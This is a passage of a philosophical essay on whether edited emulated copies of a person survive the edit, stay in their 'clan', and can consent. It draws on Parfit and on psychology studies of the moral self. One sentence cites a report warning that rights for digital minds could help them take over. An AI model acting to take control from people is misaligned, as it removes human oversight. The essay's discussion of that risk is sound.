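| Lewis's shared stages | She shared the original's life before the scan, if continuity holds | Yes | Yes, if continuity holds |
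| Cerullo's branching identity | Yes, as one branch among many, if continuity holds | Yes | Yes, if continuity holds |
| Walker's types and tokens | Same type after a small edit, perhaps not after a large one | Same type, if the type is broad | Perhaps a new type |
| Parfit on what matters | No, but she may have most of what matters | Almost all that matters usually remains | Anything from an improvement to nearly as bad as death |

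On nearly every view, a running copy survives a small or medium edit, as long as nobody also runs her saved state. Opponents of the mandate who call such edits killing are probably wrong, and would do better to object to what the survivor loses. The theories disagree mainly about large edits.

### Losing a tenth of oneself every year

A regulator might order a new round of alterations every year, because attackers can steal altered copies and learn from them. Suppose, for illustration, that on an ordinary day 1,000 direct connections link the pilot to herself the day before, and that each alteration removes 10% of them. On the day of an edit, 900 remain. Parfit's threshold is half the ordinary number, here 500, so she is still strongly connected to the day before, and continuity holds. During the year she forms new memories and plans, and by the next edit she again has about 1,000 connections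 to the previous day. The same happens every year, so continuity holds across all the edits.

Her connections with the woman she was before the first edit, by contrast, diminish with each edit. If each yearly edit removes 10% of the remaining connections and none come back, the share left after n years is 0.9ⁿ, which falls below half at the seventh edit. Ordinary life also wears connections away, and the table includes a purely illustrative loss of another 5% a year for this.

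| Years since the first edit began | Ordinary life only | Yearly edits only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| 5 | 77% | 59% | 46% |
| 10 | 60% | 35% | 21% |
| 20 | 36% | 12% | 4% |

After 20 years, an unaltered copy would have kept more than a third of her old connections, and an altered one about a twenty-fifth. The altered copy would be like Quinquagesima, the fiftieth person in Parfit's imagined line of descent from Eve. Quinquagesima can still speak and swim as Eve could, but she has none of the memories, aims or traits that distinguished Eve from other people. Parfit suggests that someone who has changed this much might reasonably attribute an old action to an earlier self.

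Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, would probably say that the pilot has still survived. They point out that a man of 80 may have lost every memory of his childhood, yet nobody thinks the child died. On their account, identity can fade gradually while the person fully survives.

But continuity is too easy to preserve to be much of a safeguard. If engineers made the same 10% edit every day, and new connections replaced the old ones, she would always be strongly connected to the day before, but after 44 days she would have less than 1% of her original connections. Parfit's reasons for rejecting the view that only continuity matters apply here. Most people would be appalled to learn that in two days they would remember nothing earlier than tomorrow, even though tomorrow would link that day to today. They also want to keep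 loving the people they love and to keep the parts of their character that they value.

The pace of editing can also change the verdict. One edit that removed 60% of the pilot's connections in a day would leave 400, fewer than Parfit is prepared to call enough. Nine yearly edits of 10% would remove slightly more in total, 61%, but each would leave 90% of the connections she had just before it, well above Parfit's threshold. Wiley and Koene argue that speed makes no difference when engineers replace a brain's neurons with exact working equivalents, because the fast and slow methods end with the same brain. That argument doesn't carry over to edits that change the mind, because a woman edited over several years has time to adapt and becomes someone different from the woman who wakes up after one large edit. Still, a legislature that limited each alteration to 10% would not limit the total.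 To do that, it would need to measure her against a fixed starting point, such as her state before the first edit.

Nobody knows how to take that measurement. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, propose judging an emulation's fidelity with a battery of tests of, for example, memory, language, planning and the recall of particular personal events. A regulator could run similar tests before and after an edit. But Linssen and Koene say that no universal battery exists and that even a comprehensive one would be necessary but not sufficient. They also warn that mistakes in reconstructing a scanned brain could erase or distort memories, and that uploading itself would probably change a person's needs and goals. Even an unaltered copy may therefore have lost some connections with the original woman.

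### Vagueness, small changes and tampering

Many small changes to a copy's file could together turn her into someone else, even if no single change would. A defender of the mandate might argue that they couldn't, because changing one number doesn't make her a different person, and neither does changing one more. This argument has the same form as the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which someone removes grains of sand one at a time and no single removal seems to make the difference. The same reasoning would show that a single grain is a heap, and that Greta Garbo is the same person as Derek Parfit, since one could in principle be changed into the other in small steps.

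Parfit accepts that there are borderline cases but denies that they involve some further fact we don't know. If a club stops meeting, and some members later start one with the same name and rules, we can know everything that happened without being able to say whether it is the same club. A regulator could still choose a line, say at 30% of connections altered, as other laws choose an age of majority. But on Parfit's view it would be irrational to treat an edit just below an arbitrary line as ordinary survival and one just above it as death. The regulator might use the line to decide which edits need a judge's approval, but an edit of 29% could still be harmful.

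Another defence is that a small random change can't matter when ordinary life changes people more. This seems right about identity. Kent imagines an emulated life with one or two passing glitches that have no lasting effect, such as one dot in the person's vision briefly changing colour, or a feeling shifting faintly. He thinks this life would have almost exactly the same value as one without the glitches. He is discussing the value of lives, but the point also applies to identity, because people go through changes this small every day and remain the same people.

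This argument supports the mandate less than it appears to. If an edit changes a copy less than a month of living does, then a month of living might disrupt the attacker's script about as well, and the regulator could wait instead of requiring the edit. Engineers can make the edit more effective by aiming it at the weakness, but then it is no longer random, and even a small change may matter a great deal to her. Survival is also a very low standard for judging an edit, since people can survive a mugging and still be wronged by it.

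A critic of the mandate can reply that the cause of a change matters as well as its size. One version of the psychological theory supports this. Parfit distinguishes three versions by the causes of continuity they accept. The Narrow version requires the normal cause, the Wide version accepts any reliable cause, and the Widest accepts any cause. On the Narrow version, someone's character can change radically without a break in continuity if she changes it deliberately, grows older, or responds naturally to experience. But continuity of character fails if a radical, unwanted change comes from abnormal interference, "such as direct tampering with the brain".

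Strictly, the Narrow version rules out every emulation as a continuation of the original woman, because the normal cause of human memory includes the continued existence of a brain. Suppose we adapt it to emulated people by treating the ordinary running of the program as the normal cause. Two copies could then receive the same large edit and differ in whether they survive it. The volunteer's character might be continuous because she wanted the change and arranged it, but the conscript's would not be, because she did neither. Consent would then affect whether a copy survives as well as whether the law has wronged her. Small edits would not raise this problem, because they aren't radical.

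Parfit thinks that any cause of continuity is enough. He compares unusual causes to artificial eyes, which might give a blind person visual experiences as good as those of sight, even if we refused to call this seeing. The comparison is persuasive for unusual causes that preserve a connection, such as a scanner or a saved state, but much less so for those that destroy one.

Suppose two copies have become equally wary of strangers. One was swindled, thought about it for a month and decided to be more careful. An engineer made the other wary overnight. The first copy has more connections with her earlier self, because she remembers why she changed and her caution grew out of things she already believed. Connectedness therefore already covers part of why the cause of a change seems to matter. The other part is that the engineer changed the second copy without asking her. She has good reason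 to complain about that, but her complaint concerns her rights, including the right to psychological continuity that some writers claim, and she can make it without arguing that she has become someone else.

### What people who work on preserving brains expect

The closest thing to an expert poll comes from biostasis, the long-term preservation of people in the hope that future technology can revive them. McKenzie and colleagues invited 46 people who work or have worked in the field to complete a questionnaire between April and June 2025, and 22 did. They asked respondents whether an optimal whole brain emulation would count as revival for them. Those with no interest in biostasis for themselves could answer as they imagined someone who had signed up would.

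| Answer | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Mostly or fully expect revival and continuity of experience | 13 (59%) |
| Lean towards revival | 3 (14%) |
| Unsure | 1 (5%) |
| Lean against revival | 1 (5%) |
| Mostly or fully expect that it would not be revival | 4 (18%) |

So 16 of the 22 at least leaned towards revival. The group was small and recruited through conference speakers and professional networks, and McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that people who choose this field are likely to be optimistic about it. They also say a future version should probably separate "mostly" from "fully", since most respondents chose that combined answer. Philosophers are more evenly split. In a survey on the teletransporter cited by McKenzie and colleagues, 40.1% of philosophers considered it death, 35.2% considered it survival, and 7.5% thought there was no fact of the matter.

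A legislature can learn little about the mandate from either result. The biostasis question was about one emulation, as good as engineers could make it, and didn't cover a million copies or a deliberate change to any of them. Someone could easily believe that she would wake up as a faithful emulation but doubt that she would wake up as an altered one.

Altered copies can't settle whether they are the same person by telling us who they are. One respondent explained that even a faithful emulation couldn't settle it this way, because a person who was enthusiastic about emulation would become an emulation who was enthusiastic about it, and a doubter would probably wake up unhappy. Parfit makes the same point about his spectrum, where the patients' beliefs about who they are can't show who they are. Altered copies raise a further difficulty, because the edit may have changed the beliefs and feelings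 on which their answers depend. If engineers have made a woman a little more cheerful, and she says cheerfully that she is still herself, her cheerfulness is not evidence that she is right.

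## Whether an altered copy still belongs to its clan

An altered copy can remain the same person and still lose her membership in the clan. She could then lose her savings, her professional reputation and her say in decisions that affect her. Whether she still belongs depends on what makes someone a member. The obvious candidates are descent, likeness, and recognition by the other copies.

### Three tests of membership

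Hanson defines a clan by descent. No alteration can remove a copy from the clan under this test, because an edited file still comes from the original woman's scan. The test is easy to apply if someone keeps honest records of which file each copy came from. It gives a strange answer only in extreme cases. If engineers changed a copy step by step into Greta Garbo, as in Parfit's spectrum, the resulting woman would still belong to the clan despite having nothing in common with its other members.

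A likeness test would admit anyone who resembles the other members closely enough. But copies also grow apart without being altered. After ten years apart, the harbour pilot and the tax inspector may well differ more than two copies fresh from the template, one of whom has been altered to dislike coffee. A clan that excluded the altered copy for being unlike the rest would have to exclude the pilot too. It would also have to decide whom a member must resemble. An altered copy is less like the template than an unaltered one is, but if the standard is the majority, the mandate could leave the clan without one. With five variants of 200,000 copies each, including the unaltered copies, no variant is a majority.

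Under the recognition test, a copy belongs to the clan if the other members accept her. A copy whose edit nobody can notice is unlikely to fail this test unless a public register lists her as altered. Attackers could also use such a register to work out which copies still share the old weakness, which is a good reason not to publish one.

| Test | Unnoticeable edit | Shift in taste or mood | Change to values or memories |
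|---|---|---|---|
| Descent | Member | Member | Member |
| Likeness | Member | Probably a member, since unaltered copies also differ this much | Doubtful |
| Recognition | Member, unless a record exposes her | Depends on whether the others mind | Most at risk, especially if her moral character changes |

None of these tests depends on whether the altered copy is the same person as before. The members of a clan are already different people from each other, so being a different person can't disqualify anybody. If a large edit did end one person and begin another, the new person would still descend from the original woman and would probably remember the same childhood as the rest of the clan. A copy who has only become slower to trust strangers is the same person on nearly every view, but the others might still vote her out.

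### Hanson's clans and Caplan's owners

Hanson expects clan unity to depend on both how alike copies are and whether they identify with one another. In a passage that Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson predicts that if an em makes a plan and then splits into many copies to carry it out, the copies will probably feel that they are the same person. Copies who openly disagree will probably see themselves more as different people, so clans may discourage open disagreement to hold their members together. Clans may also emphasise a shared mental style and shared early memories, and play down recent opinions and memories, which often differ. Members of a large clan would know that they could talk to perhaps billions of "super-twins" or ask them for help, and they might feel like expatriates among other clans.

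If Hanson is right, what an edit changes matters more than its size. An edit to a recent political opinion affects something that clans would play down anyway. Making a copy warier changes her mental style, and removing a childhood memory takes away part of what clan members have in common.

How the edit came about would also matter. If the woman had decided before she was copied that her copies should vary for their own safety, each altered copy would be carrying out a plan she remembers making, and by Hanson's reasoning the copies might go on feeling like one person. A mandate that half the clan resents could divide it even if the edits were trivial, because it would give the copies something to disagree about openly.

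These are one economist's extrapolations. Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist who reviewed *The Age of Em* on Computational Complexity, reports that Hanson gives such a world odds of one in a thousand. Fortnow also doubts that ems would be as rational as Hanson expects, because they would only be emulated humans. Hanson replied in the comments that he was relying less on rationality than on culture, which can pressure people into being "okay with doing what that culture needs". That makes the forecast more believable but also more worrying, since a clan that could persuade its members to accept altered copies could presumably also persuade them to be altered themselves.

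Caplan sees no reason for ems to form clans, because he expects most of them to be "robot-like" and devoted to their human owners. In his scenario, "Humans own ems, ems own nothing." He argues that neither most people nor their courts would see ems as human, and that humans would choose which brains to copy and could pick docile ones. He also argues that employers usually have some reason to treat workers well because they don't know what each worker can do, but an em's employer could find out by testing a few dozen copies under extreme threats, and then hold every other copy to that standard.

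One of his readers, Peter McCluskey, replied that ems could run so fast that an owner who checked on them once a day would see ordinary workers only once every three or four years of the workers' own time. Managers might work for millennia between checks. He thought that slavery had not usually worked well with so little supervision, and that firms run by ems with more freedom would outcompete the rest.

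Caplan is predicting what people would do to emulated people. If those people are conscious, his scenario is a reason to give them legal protection. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a case for such protection, including rights for digital people to hold property, make contracts and sue humans for damages, though it warns that some rights could make it easier for digital minds to take over. Still, Caplan's point matters to any account of clans, because if the copies can't own anything or make contracts, the clan has nothing to share, and membership gives an altered copy only the company of the others.

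### Which changes make someone seem like a different person

No one can yet observe how copies would treat an altered member, but psychologists have studied how people react when somebody's mind changes. Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, asked 148 Americans to read a story about Jim, who has a partial brain transplant after an accident. Each participant read one of five versions and rated the statement that the recipient was still Jim, from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree). The average was 2.3 if nothing in his mind had changed and 2.7 if he could no longer recognise objects. It was 3.7 both in the version where he lost his memories of his life and in the one where he lost his desires. The highest average was 4.8, in the version where he lost his moral conscience, and it was the only one on the "not Jim" side of the midpoint.

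In a second study, which is closer to an alteration, Strohminger and Nichols asked 209 people to imagine pills that each permanently removed one trait and changed nothing else. They rated how much each of 62 pills would change a person, from 0% (the same person as before) to 100% (completely different). The right-hand column matches each category with an edit that a regulator might propose for our clan.

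| Category of trait | Average change | A comparable edit |
|---|---|---|
| Moral traits | 60.7% | Making her able to turn away a sick child |
| Personality | 51.8% | Making her slower to trust strangers |
| Desires and preferences | 40.4% | Putting her off coffee |
| Memories | 39.2% | Removing the memory of her brother's death |
| Perception | 37.7% | Slightly altering her colour vision |

The comparison with edits is loose, because the pills removed traits entirely and an edit might only weaken them. The memory score also hides large differences. Knowing how to ride a bike and memories of commuting came last of all 62 items, and remembering a brother's death would surely matter more. Even so, a regulator who ranked edits by how much of the file they changed could easily misjudge how the other copies would react. Empathy for the suffering of others had one of the highest scores in the study,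 64.3%, and it is close to the trait that the swindler exploits.

Strohminger and Nichols then turned to real patients in *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015), surveying 248 volunteers from online support groups, mostly spouses of people with one of three diseases. Of the patients, 76 had frontotemporal dementia, which often damages moral behaviour, 114 had Alzheimer's disease, and 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects movement. The volunteers rated whether the patient was still the same person underneath, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). The average ratings were 2.99 for frontotemporal dementia, 3.37 for Alzheimer's and 4.22 for ALS. The diseases didn't differ reliably in how much they impaired daily life, so severity alone doesn't explain the differences in ratings.

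In a statistical model that included several symptoms, moral change was by far the strongest predictor of whether the patient seemed like a different person, with a standardised coefficient of 0.73. Loss of language had a weak effect (0.15), and memory loss had no measurable effect. The relationship between patient and relative also suffered, in the model entirely because the patient seemed like someone else. A clan might react similarly to an altered copy. But the same relatives reported both the moral changes and the loss of identity, so an angry or exhausted spouse could have exaggerated both.

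Whether a change is for better or worse seems to matter, as well as which trait changes. Phineas Gage, a railway worker, survived an iron rod through his brain in 1848, and acquaintances said that his character had changed so much for the worse that he was "no longer Gage". Tobia (2015), in *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, gave 140 people a story in which Phineas changed either from kind to cruel or from cruel to kind. On a scale from 1 (definitely the same person) to 7 (definitely a different one), the average was 3.26 for the man who got worse and 2.61 for the man who improved. The difference is modest, and both averages fall on the "same person" side. *Investigating the Moral Self* describes later work in which moral improvement, like moral decline, disrupted identity more than memory loss did.

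Related findings have held up in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, a 2025 replication whose methods reviewers approved in advance. About 800 people rated whether a change reflected someone's "true self", the person they really are deep down. The average rating was 6.81 for morally good changes, 5.74 for neutral ones and 5.23 for bad ones. The true self may be closer than numerical identity to what a clan would care about.

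An edit to a copy's values would make this asymmetry awkward, because the altered and unaltered copies would no longer agree on what counts as an improvement. If the edit left a copy able to turn away a sick child, the unaltered copies might think she had become callous, while she might think she had finally grown up and become more herself. Each would be judging by her own values, but the engineers would have chosen the altered copy's values.

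### One person in two places, and two who differ

Many ordinary people will say that one person can be in two places at once. Weaver and Turri ran six experiments on this, with between 100 and 154 people each, for *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*. In the first, a man called Derek uses a teletransporter on Earth, and one figure steps out on Venus to hug his wife while another steps out on Mars to hug his mother. Of those who read this version, 70% chose "Derek hugged his wife and Derek hugged his mother" as the best description, but only 56% placed him on both planets when asked where he was. In another experiment, it made no difference whether the two figures stayed apart for a second, an hour or a week. In a further experiment, 88% overall placed Derek on both planets, and it made no difference whether both figures gained five pounds or one gained five pounds and the other lost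 five.

None of this involved altering anyone's mind, and Weaver and Turri wondered whether drastic psychological differences would change the result. Woike, Collard and Hood (2020) came closer to testing that in *Putting your money where your self is*. They asked 1,525 people to imagine an accident in hyperspace that would split them in two. Each resulting person would inherit some of the participant's features (body, personality, memory, friends and possessions) and the rest from a random stranger.

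In the first study, 704 people divided $100,000 of compensation between the two, and only memory and personality clearly affected the split. In the second, 821 people had to choose one of the two as heir to a relative's estate. The odds of choosing someone were about 9.5 times as high if that person had the participant's memories, and 3.7 times as high if they had the participant's personality. Body and friends mattered slightly, and possessions made no reliable difference. On average, participants rejected the statement that they would be two people afterwards, but some agreed strongly. Agreement was higher when memory and personality had gone to different people.

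Woike and colleagues also asked which features matter for identity, and moral values came below memory and personality, which conflicts with Strohminger and Nichols. But Woike's participants imagined their own future and decided who should get their money, while Strohminger and Nichols asked about Jim, who was somebody else. People may want their own memories to survive but look for decency in others. If so, an altered copy who has lost her memories but kept her character might feel like a stranger to herself and still be welcome in the clan.

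These averages are also hard to apply to a clan, because they summarise many different people and a clan consists of copies of one person. *Investigating the Moral Self* reports that people who score high on a measure of psychopathy give moral traits much less special weight, or none. A clan copied from such a person might hardly notice that an edit had made some of its members crueller. A regulator could predict a particular clan's reaction better by asking a few of its members than by consulting a survey of the public.

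### What these judgements show about identity

The experiments provide little evidence on the philosophers' question of whether a copy survives an edit. The psychologists Starmans and Bloom objected in 2018 that this line of research confuses identity with similarity. Someone who says that Jim without a conscience is "not Jim" may only mean that he is very unlike the old Jim. *The Moral Self and Moral Duties* responded by asking what people think they owe to someone who has changed, since we can have duties to a friend that we don't have to a stranger who merely resembles him. It argued that similarity can't explain all the earlier results, but conceded that its own design couldn't completely separate similarity from identity.

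Everyday language adds to the doubt. *One—But Not the Same* points out that we can say a man is "not the same person" he was as a boy while using "he" for both. Using the same pronoun commits us to there being one man throughout. Similarly, a wife who says her husband is no longer the man she married doesn't usually mean that the man she married has died.

Tobia leaves open two ways of reading his results. If the direction of a change has nothing to do with identity, intuitions that depend on it are poor evidence. If it does matter, identity partly depends on what we value, and we can't settle who someone is before asking what she deserves. The first reading seems safer for a legislature, because on the second a regulator could make an edit look survivable by persuading people that it was an improvement. Tobia's *Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics* also urges care, because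 many of the hardest decisions about the brain concern enhancement or decline. A contributor to The Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium* on that paper agrees that the asymmetry is dangerous, because a common-sense notion of identity seems to underlie many moral and legal decisions.

The same answers are much better evidence about recognition, though, because whether the other members of the clan accept an altered copy depends on what they think of her, even if they are confused about metaphysics. The experiments suggest that they would accept a change in her tastes more readily than a change in her conscience.

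### The dispute over deep brain stimulation

Surgeons already alter people's minds by acting directly on the brain. In deep brain stimulation, they implant electrodes that send electrical pulses to particular regions, for example to treat Parkinson's disease or severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. *Cultivating conscience*, a bioethics paper on treating antisocial young people, notes conflicting opinions about whether someone becomes "a different person" after such a procedure. Patients, relatives and clinicians sometimes worry that stimulating circuits for emotion or judgement could change who the patient is.

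*Shaping the Future of Psychiatric Neurosurgery*, a 2025 review, answers that decades of clinical experience suggest transformative changes of personality are rare. Patients often say "I feel like myself again", which the review takes as a sign that surgery removes an illness that had hidden the authentic person. That may well be true, but Tobia's results suggest that people would say the same after any change they regard as an improvement, so we can't use such statements to judge how much a patient has changed.

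Surgery also starts from better conditions than an edit does. A patient with severe obsessions is ill and usually wants the operation, whereas an altered copy was well beforehand, has no healthier self to return to and may not have wanted the edit. The review adds that even a welcome recovery can unsettle a family, particularly when the patient has long depended on relatives. Clans should probably expect some strain even over edits that everybody likes.

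### What members would share

Bostrom and Shulman offer the best argument for treating copies as a group. We hold a person responsible for what she did many years ago, although she may have changed a great deal since, and two copies that split last week can be more alike than the same woman at 20 and at 60. They suggest that related instances of a mind may therefore have shared rights and responsibilities, for instance over intellectual property or reputation. This is a tentative argument by analogy, and it works better for what happened before the split than for what happened after it. An older woman has her younger self's memories of what she did, but a copy has no memory of anything another copy did after they split.

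An altered copy could lose property rights if her clan expels her. Bostrom and Shulman observe that a set of copies might depend for its livelihood on the intellectual property its members embody. In our clan this is the original woman's skill, which every copy carries in her mind. A clan that expelled an altered copy might want to stop her from competing with it, but she can't leave her skill behind. Bostrom and Shulman think the law might have to restrict individual copies from selling such property, so that people still have an incentive to train good minds. A reasonable compromise would let an expelled copy keep working but forbid her to sell copies of her file.

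Reputation is harder to divide. Customers hire a clan's members because they expect each one to work as well as the last, and an edited copy might not. The clan would be entitled to ask an altered copy to pass its usual tests of work before she used its name. If she passed, the clan would have no good commercial reason to refuse her.

Suppose the original woman defrauded a bank before she was scanned. The bank should be repaid once, from the clan's common assets, rather than once by each of the million copies. Punishment is harder to divide, because a year in prison for each copy would add up to a million years for one fraud. An alteration shouldn't cancel the debt, because copies could then have themselves altered to avoid paying. *Human Indignity* (2018) quotes a similar warning about algorithms that control companies: if copies exist in three jurisdictions and each is a legal person, seizing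 the assets of one has no effect on the others. It is less clear whether an edit that removed the greed behind the fraud should reduce the blame. *The Moral Self and Moral Duties* asks whether people would blame someone less for an earlier crime if he had since lost his memories or conscience, and leaves the question to future research.

Copies should not generally be held responsible for what other copies do after the split, since they are adults living separate lives. But a clan could still agree to pay for harm its members cause while working under its name, much as a company pays for its employees' mistakes. *Distributed Human Identity* (2026) suggests adapting corporate liability to AI replicas of living people, with responsibility spread out but anchored to a human source. Anchoring it this way suits a replica acting on someone's behalf, but it would be unfair to the original woman,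 who has no control over a million independent people.

Votes raise a different problem, because exact copies are likely to vote alike. Bostrom and Shulman argue that once somebody can mass-produce minds that support any cause, society must either change the rule of one vote per person or regulate the copying. Alteration could also shift power inside a clan. Suppose a clan has a million copies, of which 200,000 stay identical and the rest become unique. If each unique copy voted independently and was equally likely to vote yes or no, the gap between their yes and no votes would typically be about 900, the square root of 800,000. The identical copies, a fifth of the clan, would then decide almost every vote. Real altered copies would still have much in common, so the effect would be weaker, but a clan that votes on whether to keep its altered members should worry about it.

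An altered copy who stays in the clan should share both its assets and its debts. If the clan expels her, it should pay her a share of its assets and stop charging her for its debts. Without this rule, a clan in financial trouble could alter its least popular members, expel them and leave them with the debts.

### A contract signed before the split

Suppose the harbour pilot signs a three-year contract in January to guide ships for a port, which pays her $90,000 in advance. In February an operator saves her state, stops her, and starts the saved state on two machines. Both copies remember signing, and they divide the money equally. In March the mandate takes effect. Engineers make one copy slower to trust strangers, while the other obtains a delay. The port wants the altered copy to start work, but she says she never signed anything.

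She is right on some theories of identity. Neither woman is numerically identical to the signatory, because the signatory has branched. But then the unaltered copy never signed either, and anyone could escape a contract by having herself copied, so contract law among copies can't sensibly depend on numerical identity. Tobia considers a solution in which two numerically different people can be "legally identical", sharing property and taxes. Descent looks like the right basis for that legal link when a contract was signed before a split, because both copies come from the woman who signed and both received some of the money.

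The two copies don't each owe the port three years of work, though, because it paid for only one pilot. If the unaltered copy does the whole three years, the port has no further claim on the altered copy, who should pass her $45,000 on to the unaltered one. They could also share the job. So far, the alteration has made no difference to what they owe.

The alteration matters if the unaltered copy dies or disappears and the port has only the altered one left. If she can still guide ships properly, she should do so, even if she is a little warier. But the work may require her to rely quickly on captains she has never met, and the edit may have made her too hesitant to do that safely. Many legal systems release people from a contract when an event outside their control makes the work impossible or radically different from what they agreed to. A compulsory alteration would be such an event. She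 should return the unearned part of the advance, and the government that ordered the edit should cover any further loss to the port. If she had volunteered for the edit, knowing what it would do to her work, her claim to be released would be much weaker.

A large edit might leave her able to pilot a ship but with no interest in ships. People who lose interest in their work don't normally escape their contracts, but a government engineer doesn't usually cause that loss of interest. Courts in common-law countries rarely force anyone to perform personal work, and normally award money instead. So the dispute would again be about who pays, and the answer would depend largely on who chose the edit.

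Suppose the contract also promises the pilot a month's leave each year. The port might try to hold her to the work but refuse her the leave, on the ground that she is no longer the woman it made the promise to. Tobia's second experiment used a story of Parfit's that raises the same difficulty. A young Russian nobleman arranges to give his land to the peasants and makes his wife promise not to release him if he later changes his mind. When he is old, he asks her to release him. If he has become a different person, he can't release her from a promise she made to somebody else. Among 140 participants, those who read this version were less inclined to call him the same person than those who read a version in which he came to favour the peasants (3.63 against 2.85 on the seven-point scale). Being a different person would deny the nobleman a power he wants, but it would free the pilot from work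 she doesn't want. If a court let the port refuse her leave because she is a different person, it would have to let her refuse the work for the same reason.

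## Consent before a copy first runs

If engineers edit a copy's file before it first runs, the copy wakes up already altered and has had no chance to refuse, so any consent must have come from someone else. The original person might claim to be deciding about her own future, or to be acting as a parent does for a child. The clan might also claim to decide collectively. How good these claims are depends partly on whether the copy is the same person as the original.

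### Who could agree for her

IEET's *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically*, an essay about software versions of living people, argues that such a copy and its biological original are one person. On this view, the original's request is the only consent needed, just as someone may authorise any number of plastic surgeries on her own face.

The comparison with surgery works only if the woman who agrees also lives with the result. A surgical patient wakes up with the new face, but if the original woman survives the scan, she keeps her old mind and the copy wakes up slower to trust strangers. On most theories of identity, no member of a clan of a million copies is the original anyway. Branching identity supports the essay's comparison best because it treats every copy as a genuine continuation of her.

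Even on that view, it matters when she agrees. Before the scan, she is deciding for everyone who will continue her life, and each copy will remember having agreed. A year later, she is one branch deciding for the others, and has no more right to authorise changes to the harbour pilot than the pilot has to authorise surgery on her brain. If an employer makes a new template from a copy who has worked for five years, the new copies share that copy's past up to the day the employer saved her, so her agreement would matter more than the original's.

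For minds that are new people, the same essay relies instead on consent from a guardian or an ethics committee. It notes that parents can consent to experimental treatment for a newborn if they are acting in the child's best interests and not mainly for the experiment's success. This approach suits an unstarted copy better if the copy is a different person from the original, but it gives the original less power than she might expect. A parent can't normally agree to an operation on one child for the sake of the neighbours' children. Similarly, a guardian should not approve an edit that mainly protects the hospitals where copies work.

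Parents decide for newborns because newborns can't decide for themselves. An unstarted copy could give an adult's answer within minutes of starting, so the only thing preventing her from refusing is someone's decision not to run her. Doctors may operate on an unconscious patient in an emergency, but if she will wake in an hour and the operation can safely be delayed, they should wait. By the same reasoning, a regulator who has time should start the copy unaltered and ask her. The regulator could also start just one copy and treat her answer as a guide to the rest. Her answer would be excellent evidence of what the others would say, but it wouldn't be their consent, and she would be a person, so nobody could simply switch her off afterwards.

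The clan claims authority over a copy as a future member, subject to its rules much as children are subject to laws made before they were born. This claim doesn't require her to be the same person as the original. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that related copies might share some rights, but they don't say that these include consenting for each other. The voters would also have a conflict of interest. Suppose 600,000 copies are running and vote to make each of the 400,000 unstarted ones unique. If an attacker steals a copy at random, each voter's chance of falling to the attack drops from 100% to 60%, and no voter has risked a bad edit. The running copies could give good evidence of what an unstarted copy would probably want, but their vote shouldn't count as her consent, because they escape the edit themselves.

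| Who agrees | If the copy is the same person as the original | If she is a different person |
|---|---|---|
| The original, before the scan | The original decides about her own future | She decides for others, though they will remember agreeing |
| The original, after the scan | One branch decides for another | She has no authority unless she is a suitable guardian |
| The original, as a parent | The role doesn't fit, since nobody is her own parent | She may decide, but only in the copy's interests |
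| The clan | It overrides a choice that belongs to one person | It may set rules for members, but the copy had no vote |

### If the alteration decides who exists

A defender of the mandate might reply that an altered copy can't complain, because without the alteration she would never have existed. Parfit (1984) examines this kind of reply in *The Non-Identity Problem*, a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*. In his example, a 14-year-old girl decides to have a child and, because she is so young, gives him a bad start in life, though his life is still worth living. We want to say that she should have waited for his sake. But if she had waited, a different egg and sperm would have produced a different child. Her decision wasn't worse for her son, since his only alternative was never to exist.

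The same thing happens on a larger scale when a community uses up its resources and lowers the quality of life for centuries. Its policy also changes who meets whom and when they conceive, so after a century or two, everyone alive is someone who would never have existed without it. As long as their lives are worth living, the policy isn't worse for any of them. Parfit thinks there must still be some moral reason against it, and the non-identity problem is the problem of finding that reason.

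A mandate to alter copies could put them in the position of the girl's son. If a regulator licensed only altered copies, an operator might edit and run a file it would otherwise have left closed. Or the edit might be large enough to produce a different person from the one who would have woken without it.

Some philosophers, such as David Boonin, accept that nobody has been wronged in such cases (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Nonidentity Problem*). Boonin thinks we object only because low wellbeing usually means that someone has been made worse off, and we forget that these cases are different. A case from Gregory Kavka makes this hard to accept. A couple sign a contract to conceive a child and hand him over as a slave for $50,000. By Boonin's reasoning, the couple wrong nobody if the child's life is worth living and they would not otherwise have conceived him. The same would be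 true of a company that edited a stored woman into a docile worker and started her only because she was docile.

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, discuss an imaginary emulation called Emma, whose makers repeatedly edit her mind to make her safe and useful. The makers might say that her life is good on balance and that the realistic alternative was not to create her. Bradley and Saad answer that benefits don't cancel wrongs, and quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who says that his support for a colleague's pay rise wouldn't justify punching her in the nose. This example doesn't fully answer the makers' defence, because the colleague could have had the rise without the punch. Bradley and Saad's argument is stronger when they say that good lives for later versions of Emma can't make up for what her makers did to earlier ones.

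Parfit's own reply is impersonal, meaning that it allows an outcome to be worse without being worse for anyone. His principle Q says that if the same number of people would live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. Suppose two large edits protect a clan equally well, but one leaves its copies chronically anxious. According to Q, choosing that edit is worse, even if the other would have created different people. This objection doesn't depend on the edit being worse for any of the anxious copies, so their consent couldn't remove it.

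Parfit goes further and argues that it makes no moral difference whether the people affected would have existed anyway. He compares two medical programmes. One treats pregnant women so that 1,000 children are born without a handicap they would otherwise have had. The other persuades women to delay conception for two months so that 1,000 different children are born without it. He thinks the programmes are equally worthwhile. On this view, repairing 1,000 faulty edits is as valuable as replacing them with better edits that produce 1,000 different people. A legislature could therefore count the damage without working out who would have existed.

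But Q doesn't help if the choice also changes how many copies exist. The cost of alteration might lead an operator to start 600,000 well-protected copies instead of 1,000,000 vulnerable ones. If we simply add up everyone's wellbeing, the larger clan could easily be better. By the same method, an enormous clan whose lives were barely worth living would be better than a smaller, happy one. Parfit calls this the repugnant conclusion. Operators who can copy a file cheaply might actually be able to create such a clan.

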